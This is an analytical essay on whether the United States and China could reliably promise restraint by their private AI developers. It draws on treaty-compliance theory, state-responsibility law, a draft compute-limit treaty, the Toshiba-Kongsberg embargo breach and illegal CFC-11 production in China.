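# Whether governments can commit on behalf of private AI firms in democracies and party-states

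## What it takes for a state to promise restraint by private firms

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Governments fund some of the research, buy the products and regulate parts of the business, but they do not normally decide what a company trains or when it releases it. A government that promises another government restraint in AI is therefore mostly promising how companies will behave. Restraint here means that a country will not build, release, sell or use some system, or will do so only under agreed safety conditions.

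Whether a state can keep a promise of restraint by private firms depends partly on what kind of state it is. The United States is a market democracy, with an elected government, independent courts and privately controlled firms. China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the government, the courts and, where it chooses, the firms. The two countries have held official talks about AI. They are home to nearly all the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

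If Washington and Beijing agreed that no company would train or release a certain kind of model, the agreement would bind only the two governments. Each would then have to make its own companies comply, and each would need some reason to think that the other had done the same.

To promise restraint by private firms, a government needs the legal power to bind every relevant firm, including small firms, foreign-owned firms and firms with computers abroad. It needs to know what those firms are doing early enough to act. To enforce its rules, it needs inspectors, prosecutors and penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. Its policy also has to be steady enough for the other side to trust. A state can have some of these without the others. For example, a legislature can pass a ban that no agency has the staff to enforce, and a security service can know what a firm is doing but have no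 lawful way to stop it.

The state's rules for firms must also last, and this requirement is the easiest to overlook. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, September 2024) counted US Executive Order 14110 among the foundations of a new regime in which companies would report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

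### Promises that fail at home

Diplomats knew this difficulty long before AI. In the standard account, *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes negotiation as a two-level game. A national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and, at the same time, with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. Bargaining abroad (Level I) produces a tentative agreement, which the domestic groups (Level II) must then ratify. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win ratification at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

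He uses "ratify" broadly, to mean any domestic decision needed to carry out an agreement. If a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund austerity and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the deal. On this reading, AI companies also take part in ratification. They have no vote on a treaty, but they can lobby against the implementing law, challenge it in court, move work abroad or quietly continue the restricted work.

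Putnam then distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot do what it promised because ratification failed. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress would not approve this. Prime Minister Sato of Japan made a promise about textiles to President Nixon that Sato could not keep. In the mid-1980s, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that the Reagan administration could cut its budget deficit, even if it sincerely meant to.

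Unwillingness to comply and inability to comply need different remedies. A government tempted to cheat may reconsider if it expects to deal with the same partner again, but that prospect has much less effect on a government that has no means of complying. Outsiders often cannot tell the two cases apart, and, as Putnam notes, a government that cheats has every reason to claim it was unable to comply. In AI, it could easily say that a company was responsible and that it could not stop the company in time. That claim would be more plausible from a government known for weak control over companies than from one known for strong control.

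A negotiator who is weak at home may get better terms by saying that the legislature would never accept a concession, though a small win-set also raises the risk that the deal collapses afterwards. Domestic constraints also exist outside democracies. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military claimed a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. China's leaders presumably also have to bargain with ministries, provinces, the armed forces and large firms, though outsiders seldom see who is involved.

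In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes put still more weight on inability. They think states rarely violate treaties wilfully. In their view, much apparent violation comes from vague treaty language, the time that social and economic change takes, and states' limited capacity to do what they promised. They illustrate the problem of capacity with two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, and any state can refrain. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is also formally a promise between states, but its real targets are power stations and drivers. To keep it, a government must pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them domestically, and the outcome depends on every step.

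An AI agreement would fall somewhere between the two. Belfield thinks governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, which would be much easier than policing drivers. That holds only while dangerous models are very expensive to train.

The Chayeses themselves say that a general tendency to comply is an assumption nobody can verify. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to them in 1996 that compliance looks good largely because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway (both essays are reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's reader on international law). Agreements that require real sacrifice need serious enforcement. Halting the most valuable work of a country's most valuable companies would surely be such a sacrifice, so the generally good record of treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with an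 agreement to do so.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

Under international law, a company's breach of an agreement usually does not count as a breach by its government. The standard statement of the rules is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs but in general not for private conduct.

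Article 8 makes an exception where a person or group is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. The instructions, direction or control must relate to that specific conduct, so general influence over a company is not enough, and neither is ownership. The Commission's commentary treats even a state-owned company as separate unless it exercises public powers or the state uses its control to bring about a particular result. If a Chinese AI firm with a Party committee and a small state shareholding trained a forbidden model on its own initiative, the act would not automatically be China's, but it would be if a ministry had ordered the training run. The same test applies to an American firm and the Pentagon.

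A state can also breach an obligation by failing to act. Many treaties oblige states to prevent something, and lawyers usually read these as duties of due diligence, which require the state to take all reasonable or necessary measures but not to guarantee the result. In the Commission's example, a host state is not responsible for the acts of private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or recover it.

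A government that promised due diligence over AI could therefore still be in compliance after a forbidden model had spread across the internet, if it had passed the required law, inspected data centres and prosecuted the offender. But if an American court struck down the statute implementing the agreement as unconstitutional, the United States could not use the ruling as an excuse, because Article 32 bars a state from relying on its internal law as a justification and Article 4 counts courts among the state's organs.

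Governments have accepted a stricter rule for space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and they must authorise and continually supervise the private ones. A state is responsible for a private body's activities even without proof that it instructed or controlled that body. The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies.

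The case of Swarm Technologies, a small Californian company, shows what the rule can and cannot do. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite operators, refused Swarm permission to launch four miniature satellites. The FCC considered them too small to track reliably, according to Engadget's *Swarm to pay $900,000 for unauthorized satellite launch* (2018). Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018 on an Indian government rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018).

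The American regulator, the FCC, had the legal power and had used it clearly and before the launch. But it did not know about the launch and had no control over the rocket. Swarm admitted the launch only after the regulator learned of it, according to the FCC's order, and the investigation revealed further unauthorised tests of Swarm's equipment. In the settlement of December 2018, Swarm admitted the violations, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. It also had to file reports before each launch for three years (Fortune, 2018).

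The agency's commissioners had sent back a smaller penalty that their own staff had negotiated. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, O'Rielly still thought the final penalty was probably too small to deter anyone and expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent. The United States was responsible for the satellites throughout, which gave it a reason to punish Swarm but did not prevent their launch. An AI model is at least as hard to bring back once its developer has published its trained parameters.

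### What a full agreement on AI would demand

The most detailed attempt to write down such a promise is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is useful because it spells out what member states would have to do domestically.

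Its limits are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model and the number of AI chips in one place, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Requirement | What each state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Legal power | Ban training above 10^24 FLOP by any entity in its jurisdiction; ban research that would make such training cheaper or better; change its statutes to allow penalties |
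| Knowledge | Within 120 days, find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with locations and, where available, serial numbers; update the register every 90 days; report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts |
| Capacity to enforce | Create or empower an agency that punishes banned research; place the chips in declared facilities under continuous monitoring; admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours |
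| Steady policy | Accept an agreement of unlimited duration; give 12 months' notice before leaving, and remove or disable the chips on the way out |

The figure of 16 chips is based on how quickly they could train a model. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and training might use half of that. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years, which is too slow to be of much use to someone evading the ban.

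But sixteen H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty reaches beyond the famous companies to universities, startups and cloud providers. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100, so the knowledge requirement is hardest to meet at the scale where the draft sets its limit.

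American law has precedents for parts of this. Congress passed a 1998 statute binding private firms to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The Fifth Amendment would allow the government to seize chips for a public purpose if it paid compensation.

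The ban on research has a weaker legal basis. The closest American parallel is the 1946 doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that doctrine is compatible with free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. An AI company ordered to stop publishing, or even to stop thinking about better training methods, would probably challenge the order in court within a week.

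China would probably find it easier than the United States to impose the ban, but harder to accept the openness that comes with it. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site wherever anyone planned a training run above 10^22 FLOP, and either side could refuse approval. The two governments would interview each other's researchers. Each would also have to protect employees who reported violations to the coalition, and other members would offer those employees asylum. The United States would no doubt dislike having Chinese inspectors in Virginia, but China would be asking foreigners to rely on legal protections for informants that the Party, which directs the courts, could withdraw at any time.

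### Three rival claims

People who think about such agreements tend to hold one of three views about which governments could deliver what they promise. One is that a party-state could, because it can order firms to comply. Beijing can stop a company without winning a vote or surviving a lawsuit, and no election will replace its policy. If this view is right, Chinese firms should stop when Beijing tells them to, including small firms far from the capital and firms whose local officials profit from the forbidden activity. The view concerns only the leadership's ability to deliver, so it gives a foreign government no reason to think that the leadership wants to comply. It also makes it harder to believe the leadership if it later says it was unable to.

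The opposing view is that a democracy's promise is worth more because its laws are public and independent courts enforce them. A foreign government can read the statute, follow the lawsuits and anticipate problems. Some evidence supports the general idea. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz, in another 1996 essay that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, found that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. But his finding does not extend to pacts between a democracy and a non-democracy, such as one between Washington and Beijing.

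Chayes and Chayes doubt that democracies are more law-abiding than other states. They cite *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), a case that arose after Congress authorised imports from Rhodesia in defiance of United Nations sanctions. The federal appeals court held that Congress was free to denounce treaty obligations and that the other branches could do nothing about it. Domestic courts enforce a state's promise only as long as the legislature leaves it in place, and they can also release a company from its obligations.

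The third view is that neither democracies nor party-states can reach every developer. Scher and colleagues had to draft provisions for a company in one country that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. Belfield's argument for control through computing power depends on frontier training staying so expensive that only a few giants can afford it. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10,000 chips would take fewer than 400 after three years.

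## Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg: two firms break the Western embargo on the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies promised one another that each government would stop its own companies from selling goods with military uses to the Soviet bloc. An AI agreement would need a promise much like this one. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg broke the embargo together, and neither government noticed. Conditions for keeping the promise were nearly ideal, since Japan and Norway were allies of the United States, which cared most about the embargo, and trade with the Soviet bloc was a small part of either economy.

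### An embargo without a treaty

The allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By the mid-1980s its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European members of NATO. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound the members, and they faced no penalty for ignoring a decision. They had to agree unanimously on three secret lists, which covered nuclear items, munitions, and civilian goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government, which then had to ask all the other members for an exception.

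CoCom had a secretariat of about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Member states enforced the embargo through their own licensing offices, customs services and police, so its strength depended on their national laws.

Japan's legal basis for enforcing the embargo was weak. In 1969 the organisers of a trade fair in China sued the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for refusing to let them export 19 of nearly 3,000 exhibits. A Tokyo court ruled the refusal illegal because the statute allowed MITI to restrict exports only for economic reasons. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed Japan's controls about three years after the scandal, found that MITI had kept applying the CoCom lists and that exporters rarely objected. In Norway, breaking the CoCom rules was not a crime, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a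 study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. Prosecutors could charge an exporter only with giving the trade ministry false information.

Members also disagreed about what the rules meant. In the mid-1970s a French company sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with Norwegian controllers. France did not refer the sale to CoCom because, unlike the United States and Britain, it did not think the embargo covered the machines. Many European engineers and businesspeople thought the lists existed mainly to protect American industry.

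### The sale

In the autumn of 1979 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked a small Japanese trading firm called Wako Koeki to find machines for cutting ship propellers. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba. The Soviet buyers wanted computer-controlled machines that could move along nine axes at once, because machines that coordinate more axes can cut more complicated curves, such as those of a propeller blade. CoCom allowed two axes, or three with special permission. The buyers told both suppliers plainly that they wanted more advanced equipment than the rules permitted.

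Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The buyers asked for controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, which signed a contract worth about $2 million on 24 April 1981. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a further $10.7 million sale in 1983 of four five-axis machines, which Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling machines.

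*The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (Tokyo District Court, 1988) explains how the company got the large machines past the ministry. Toshiba Machine fitted a two-axis control, obtained a certificate that the machine needed no CoCom approval, and planned from the start to have the control remodelled in the Soviet Union. Its paperwork described the export as a different model, the TDP 70/110, bound for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg likewise told its trade ministry that it was selling the permitted two-axis version of its NC 2000 controller.

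Neither country's customs service could check a machine's capabilities at the port. The court found that MITI's officials assumed application forms were truthful and trusted C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading companies. C. Itoh had taken over the paperwork because Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn export officials' attention. The machines reached the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and staff from both manufacturers travelled there to install them.

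### Exposure

Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager, Kazuo Kumagai, threatened to talk unless someone paid him, got nothing, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials told reporters that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. The Tokyo court accepted that Kumagai had told CoCom, and found that the people involved then agreed to destroy documents and send MITI a false report. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* reports that a law firm Toshiba hired to investigate also found that records had been burned and whistleblowers stifled.

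CoCom told Japan about the letter that same month, but very little happened for a year. In December 1986 two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo to lay out the details. According to Wicken, Japan opened a full investigation only after the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart directly. Norway heard about the case at a CoCom meeting in late January 1987. Its trade ministry looked through Kongsberg's applications, which the company had falsified, and found nothing wrong. The police searched the company's archives in March and soon confirmed the American charge, but by then the story was already in the American press.

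To officials in Washington, all this looked like reluctance. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a MITI memo had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules. Even with hindsight, it is hard to apply Putnam's distinction between governments that will not comply and governments that cannot. The companies deceived both governments, which suggests inability. But both governments had built systems that were easy to deceive, and neither investigated promptly when an ally reported a problem.

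### Penalties and repairs

The year's delay probably helped the defendants, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines ran out before the police made any arrests. On 22 March 1988 the court convicted Toshiba Machine and two managers only for later supplying twelve cutter heads, which left Yokohama in June 1984, and some software and manuals. It gave the managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year, and fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The four large machines had sold for about 4.1 billion yen, so the fine was less than 0.05% of the sale price.

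The heavier penalties came from outside the courts. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, the longest ban the law then allowed, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, which said it had not known about the sales.

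Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and its Moscow office, and charged the sales manager, a Briton, Bernhard John Green, with giving false information. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland wrote to President Reagan promising a law to make breaches of the CoCom rules a crime. The government also proposed to extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten and to increase its licensing staff of about six by half.

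The US Congress wanted harsher penalties. Members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba and Kongsberg groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that this would weaken CoCom. Large American companies that relied on Toshiba's products also objected, and Apple pointed out that it depended on Toshiba for one of its printers. The final law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, for three years, so American shops could still sell Toshiba's televisions and computers. For the same period, it barred the federal government from buying from the two firms or their parent companies.

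Japan's own reform went further than its court had. The Nomos Corporation's review gives these changes:

| | Before the scandal | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for restricting an export | Economic only | Also international peace and security |
| Longest prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |
| Time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
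| Attempted violations | Not punishable under the export law | Punishable |
| MITI staff for export licensing and strategic trade | 40 | 103 |

MITI also began requiring the original sales contract with each application. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal control programmes, though the ministry had approved only about 700 of the programmes by the time of the review. Prosecutors brought at least five more criminal cases within three years, compared with at most three in the previous thirty-five. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) records some small cases, including one in which a trading firm exported 17.6 million yen's worth of computer memory, was fined 200,000 yen and lost the right to export anything for a month. The fine was still a far larger share of the sale than Toshiba Machine's.

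Even so, MITI handled over 320,000 licence applications for controlled goods in 1989, about 3,000 for each member of its enlarged staff, so it still had to take most exporters at their word. But dishonest exporters now had more to lose, and more of their colleagues had the job of stopping them.

### A state-owned offender

The Norwegian state owned Kongsberg, so private greed explains its part in the affair less well than Toshiba Machine's, although people usually remember both companies as selling out the West for a few million dollars. Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987 and concluded that selling 112 of them broke the CoCom rules. Wicken thinks most of these were minor breaches, often involving three-axis units of a kind that governments commonly licensed when a company asked. He counts 17 that gave Soviet industry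 something the rules were meant to keep from it.

The Kongsberg division that made the controllers had hardly ever turned a profit, and it was facing closure when it signed the contract with Toshiba Machine. Its salesmen spent over 100 days a year in Eastern Europe and knew their customers well. The industry ministry, which formally owned Kongsberg, had neither the means nor the political strength to supervise it. State ownership made detection less likely, because the trade ministry left compliance largely to exporters and particularly trusted the big state company. A government's shares in an AI company would be equally poor evidence of control unless somebody in that government knew what the company was doing.

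Other Western firms, including American ones, also broke the embargo. Bown (2023) notes in *The Return of Export Controls* that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s, and that those governments found further offences once they investigated. After Washington tightened enforcement in 1982, it uncovered 2,851 attempts at illegal high-technology exports from the United States in little more than two years.

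### How much quieter?

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines by a factor of 20. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet navy had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to compensate. King's College London found estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure.

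The timing weakens the strongest claims about the sale's effect on submarine noise. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers estimated that their noise halved every three years. Submarines take years to design and build, yet quiet new classes appeared in 1984 and 1985, when only two of the large machines had been in place by December 1983. Much of a nuclear submarine's noise also comes from its machinery, which a better propeller does not make quieter. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials had contradicted one another on whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

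Soviet intelligence also learned how well the Americans could track submarines by sound from John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who ran a spy ring for 17 years. Wrubel thinks this is why the Soviet Union began looking for better propellers. The navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame for the quieter submarines on Walker, while Weinberger blamed the milling machines.

Norwegian and American specialists seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, much as American workers still did. The machines let them make many more propellers, much faster, for a fleet of about 300 submarines. The best estimate is probably that the sale did real damage, but much less than Congress was told. The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security, and counted this in the defendants' favour.

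### What failed, and whether rivals could repair it

The first failure was that neither government knew what its company was selling, and both learned of it from abroad. Enforcement was also weak, with few staff, short time limits and trivial fines. Both governments had weaker legal authority than anyone had admitted. Japan's rested on a statute that a court had already interpreted differently, and Norway had almost none. Policy was steady, but Japan's unwavering official support for CoCom, which it had joined in 1952, did not stop Toshiba Machine.

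American pressure repaired much of this within about two years, but it relied on ties that rivals mostly lack. Washington could share its evidence with Norwegian investigators, who flew there for a briefing, and Japanese licensing officials later went to learn how their American counterparts screened applications. The United States also had leverage, because Toshiba made about a tenth of its sales there, Kongsberg hoped to sell the US Navy its Penguin missile, and Norway and Japan both depended on America for their defence. Even so, Norway's defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, called sanctions "an absolutely impossible way for allies to deal with each other".

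Suppose instead that American intelligence found a Chinese company training a forbidden AI model. Showing Beijing the evidence would reveal what American intelligence can detect, and Beijing could dismiss it as a fabrication. The threat of lost trade would be weaker, because Washington already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese leader who rewrote the law on American instructions would look weak in a way that Brundtland did not, and so would an American president who did the same at China's demand.

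Rival governments that sign an AI agreement could each answer a breach by letting their own companies resume the banned work. The CoCom allies had no comparable option, since the United States could hardly punish Japan by selling milling machines to the Soviet Union itself. The threat might well keep a government attentive to what its companies do. But carrying it out would end the agreement, and few governments would want to do that over one company's offence when their own experts could not agree on how much harm it had done.

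## Illicit CFC-11 in eastern China: a central promise broken by small factories

Japan and Norway each lost track of one well-known manufacturer, while China's government lost track of many small ones in the 2010s. It had promised other governments that nobody in China would make CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone. Factories there made it anyway for several years, in amounts large enough to show up in air samples from Hawaii. Beijing had already ordered firms to comply, so the case bears directly on the view that a party-state can deliver restraint because it can give such orders.

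CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a group of chemicals once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. Makers of polyurethane foam also used it as a blowing agent, which expands the foam and stays in its bubbles. It leaks out over decades and carries chlorine to the stratosphere, where the chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

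Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by the mid-1990s and developing countries by 2010. Rich countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), China joined in 1991 and has received more from the fund than any other country. The protocol limits a country's total production of CFCs, no matter who produces them. This is stricter than a duty of due diligence, because a hidden factory could put even a conscientious government in breach.

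### Tracing the gas to its source

The first evidence came from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the concentration of the gas fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. The decline should have been speeding up if nobody was making the gas.

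Two other clues pointed to new emissions in the northern hemisphere. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so a new northern source widens the gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres, and that gap had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from East Asia in autumn, CFC-11 was rising and falling with industrial pollutants from that region, which it had not done before 2013.

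Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have needed to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The rest of the increase probably came from new production, which no country had reported.

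Hawaii is too far from Asia to show which country was responsible. A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol therefore used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and published its results in *Nature* in May 2019. These stations record spikes of pollution when the wind blows from China. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, published by Dialogue Earth, describes how the team simulated how plumes travel in real weather and found the pattern of emissions that would best explain the spikes.

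They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Four separate models showed the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei, according to *In Depth* (2019), a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, but the models could not reliably locate sources within a province.

This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Data from the two stations could not show where the rest came from, because the stations detect emissions well only from nearby areas, and the part of China they cover holds about 35% of its population. Few stations monitor the rest of Asia, Africa or South America. The remaining emissions could have come from other parts of China, other countries, or both. The global total was also uncertain.

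Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning charity, had approached 25 Chinese companies through online trading platforms to find out who was using or selling CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that 18 of them, in ten provinces, said they did. Investigators visited four factories in Hebei, and three claimed to use CFC-11 in more than 90% of their products. A laboratory later found it in foam samples from three companies.

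EIA's interviews and tests leave little doubt that the practice was common, but its estimate of the total is weaker. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Illegal CFC-11 Use* (2019), EIA's Clare Perry assumed that 70% of China's rigid foam contained CFC-11 and that the gas made up 10% of that foam's weight. China made about 2.7 million tonnes of rigid foam in 2015, implying 189,000 tonnes of CFC-11 that year. On Perry's figures, about 7% of the gas, or 13,600 tonnes, would have escaped during manufacture, close to the worldwide increase in emissions that Montzka and colleagues had found.

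But the protocol's own technology experts put illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, according to the trade news site Cooling Post. The 70% figure was probably too high, because EIA had not chosen its companies at random, and salespeople talking to a possible customer may exaggerate how much of a product they handle.

### Why the factories cheated

CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. EIA thought two government policies had also made it more attractive. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, which affected insulation. In 2013, as part of its promise on ozone, it began to phase out HCFC-141b, a common substitute that also damages ozone, though less. The price of HCFC-141b rose, which made it more profitable to break the promise on CFC-11.

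A CFC-11 plant is small enough to fit inside an existing factory. One foam maker told EIA that its suppliers in Inner Mongolia regularly moved their operations. Inspectors who raided three plants in 2018 and 2019 found one behind a seafood workshop and the other two in idle buildings belonging to a machinery firm and a resin producer. Once a supplier had blended the CFC-11 into the liquid ingredients for foam, only a chemical test could reveal it.

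China's regulators focused on the producers of ozone-depleting substances. They had consolidated production into about 50 companies, which they inspected often and kept under strict quotas. The foam makers were small and numerous, and Yang thinks policing them as closely would not have been worth the cost. Inspectors also lacked the equipment to detect CFC-11 because nobody expected it to return.

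The government also left its inspectors with an unclear rule, even though it controls the legislature and courts. The environment ministry did not clarify until September 2019 that the offence of producing "without a permit" covered substances China had already phased out.

Local authorities did much of the inspecting, and their interests differed from Beijing's. A county that closed a foam factory would lose jobs and taxes, while the embarrassment of a broken treaty would fall mainly on the central government. This is an inference, but it fits what EIA heard at an insulation factory in Hebei. Staff there said they received tips about central inspections. "Our workers pile up all the materials and hide them," they said. The sender knew the inspectors' plans, which suggests that the tips came from an official.

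Some provincial officials clearly knew about the problem before foreign scientists published anything about it. Perry quotes a 2016 report in which a Shandong environment official said the foam industry was still using a large volume of illegal CFC-11. In 2017 Shao Changying, the head of compliance at the province's environmental protection office, wrote in a Chinese trade journal that many firms in Shandong had bought or used it illegally, and blamed cheap production and the low risk of punishment. The national crackdown began only in 2018.

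Local officials did sometimes identify illegal producers. In 2015 Shandong's authorities established that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012, though this was about three years after the fact. The company's output was 13 times the 84 tonnes that the ministry counted as seized and destroyed in all its CFC-11 cases from 2010 to mid-2018.

### What Beijing conceded and disputed

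EIA gave Chinese authorities the names of ten firms in June 2018 and nine more in early July. At a meeting of the protocol's members days later, the Chinese delegation praised the *Nature* paper but denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations". The delegation said officials had followed up on all 19 firms and found no evidence against nine. The other ten cases, it said, were still open.

At the next meeting, in November, Chinese delegates said the country's monitoring system for ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak" and described a nationwide campaign against illegal production. Beijing now accepted that the gas was being made and used illegally but still disputed the scale. In May 2019, after Rigby's paper, the ministry said its own inspections did not substantiate the findings, according to Caixin's *China Denies Role in Increased Emissions of Banned Ozone-Depleting Gas* (2019).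 Hou (2019) reported in the state newspaper China Daily that a centre under the ministry had called significant use of CFC-11 in China "impossible".

Yao Bo, of China's national weather service, objected that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly 50%. Rigby's team had already allowed for an error of about that size in either direction, and the low end of its range was still 4,000 extra tonnes a year.

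Hu Jianxin of Peking University asked who could be using so much CFC-11. If only a tenth of it escapes at first, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would imply 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's entire production quota for HCFC-141b. This is a better objection, but it depends on the assumption that only a tenth escapes. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that production might have been two to four times the extra emissions. For eastern China that would be 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year, which is less than half the HCFC-141b quota and much easier to believe.

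The inspections turned up very little. China described them in a report to the protocol's members, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $200,000. In a second campaign in the summer of 2019, joint teams of central and local officers tested products at 322 firms and sent samples from 37 to laboratories. They found three underground plants, which held a total of about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. If the technology experts' estimate was even roughly right, most of the illegal producers were never caught.

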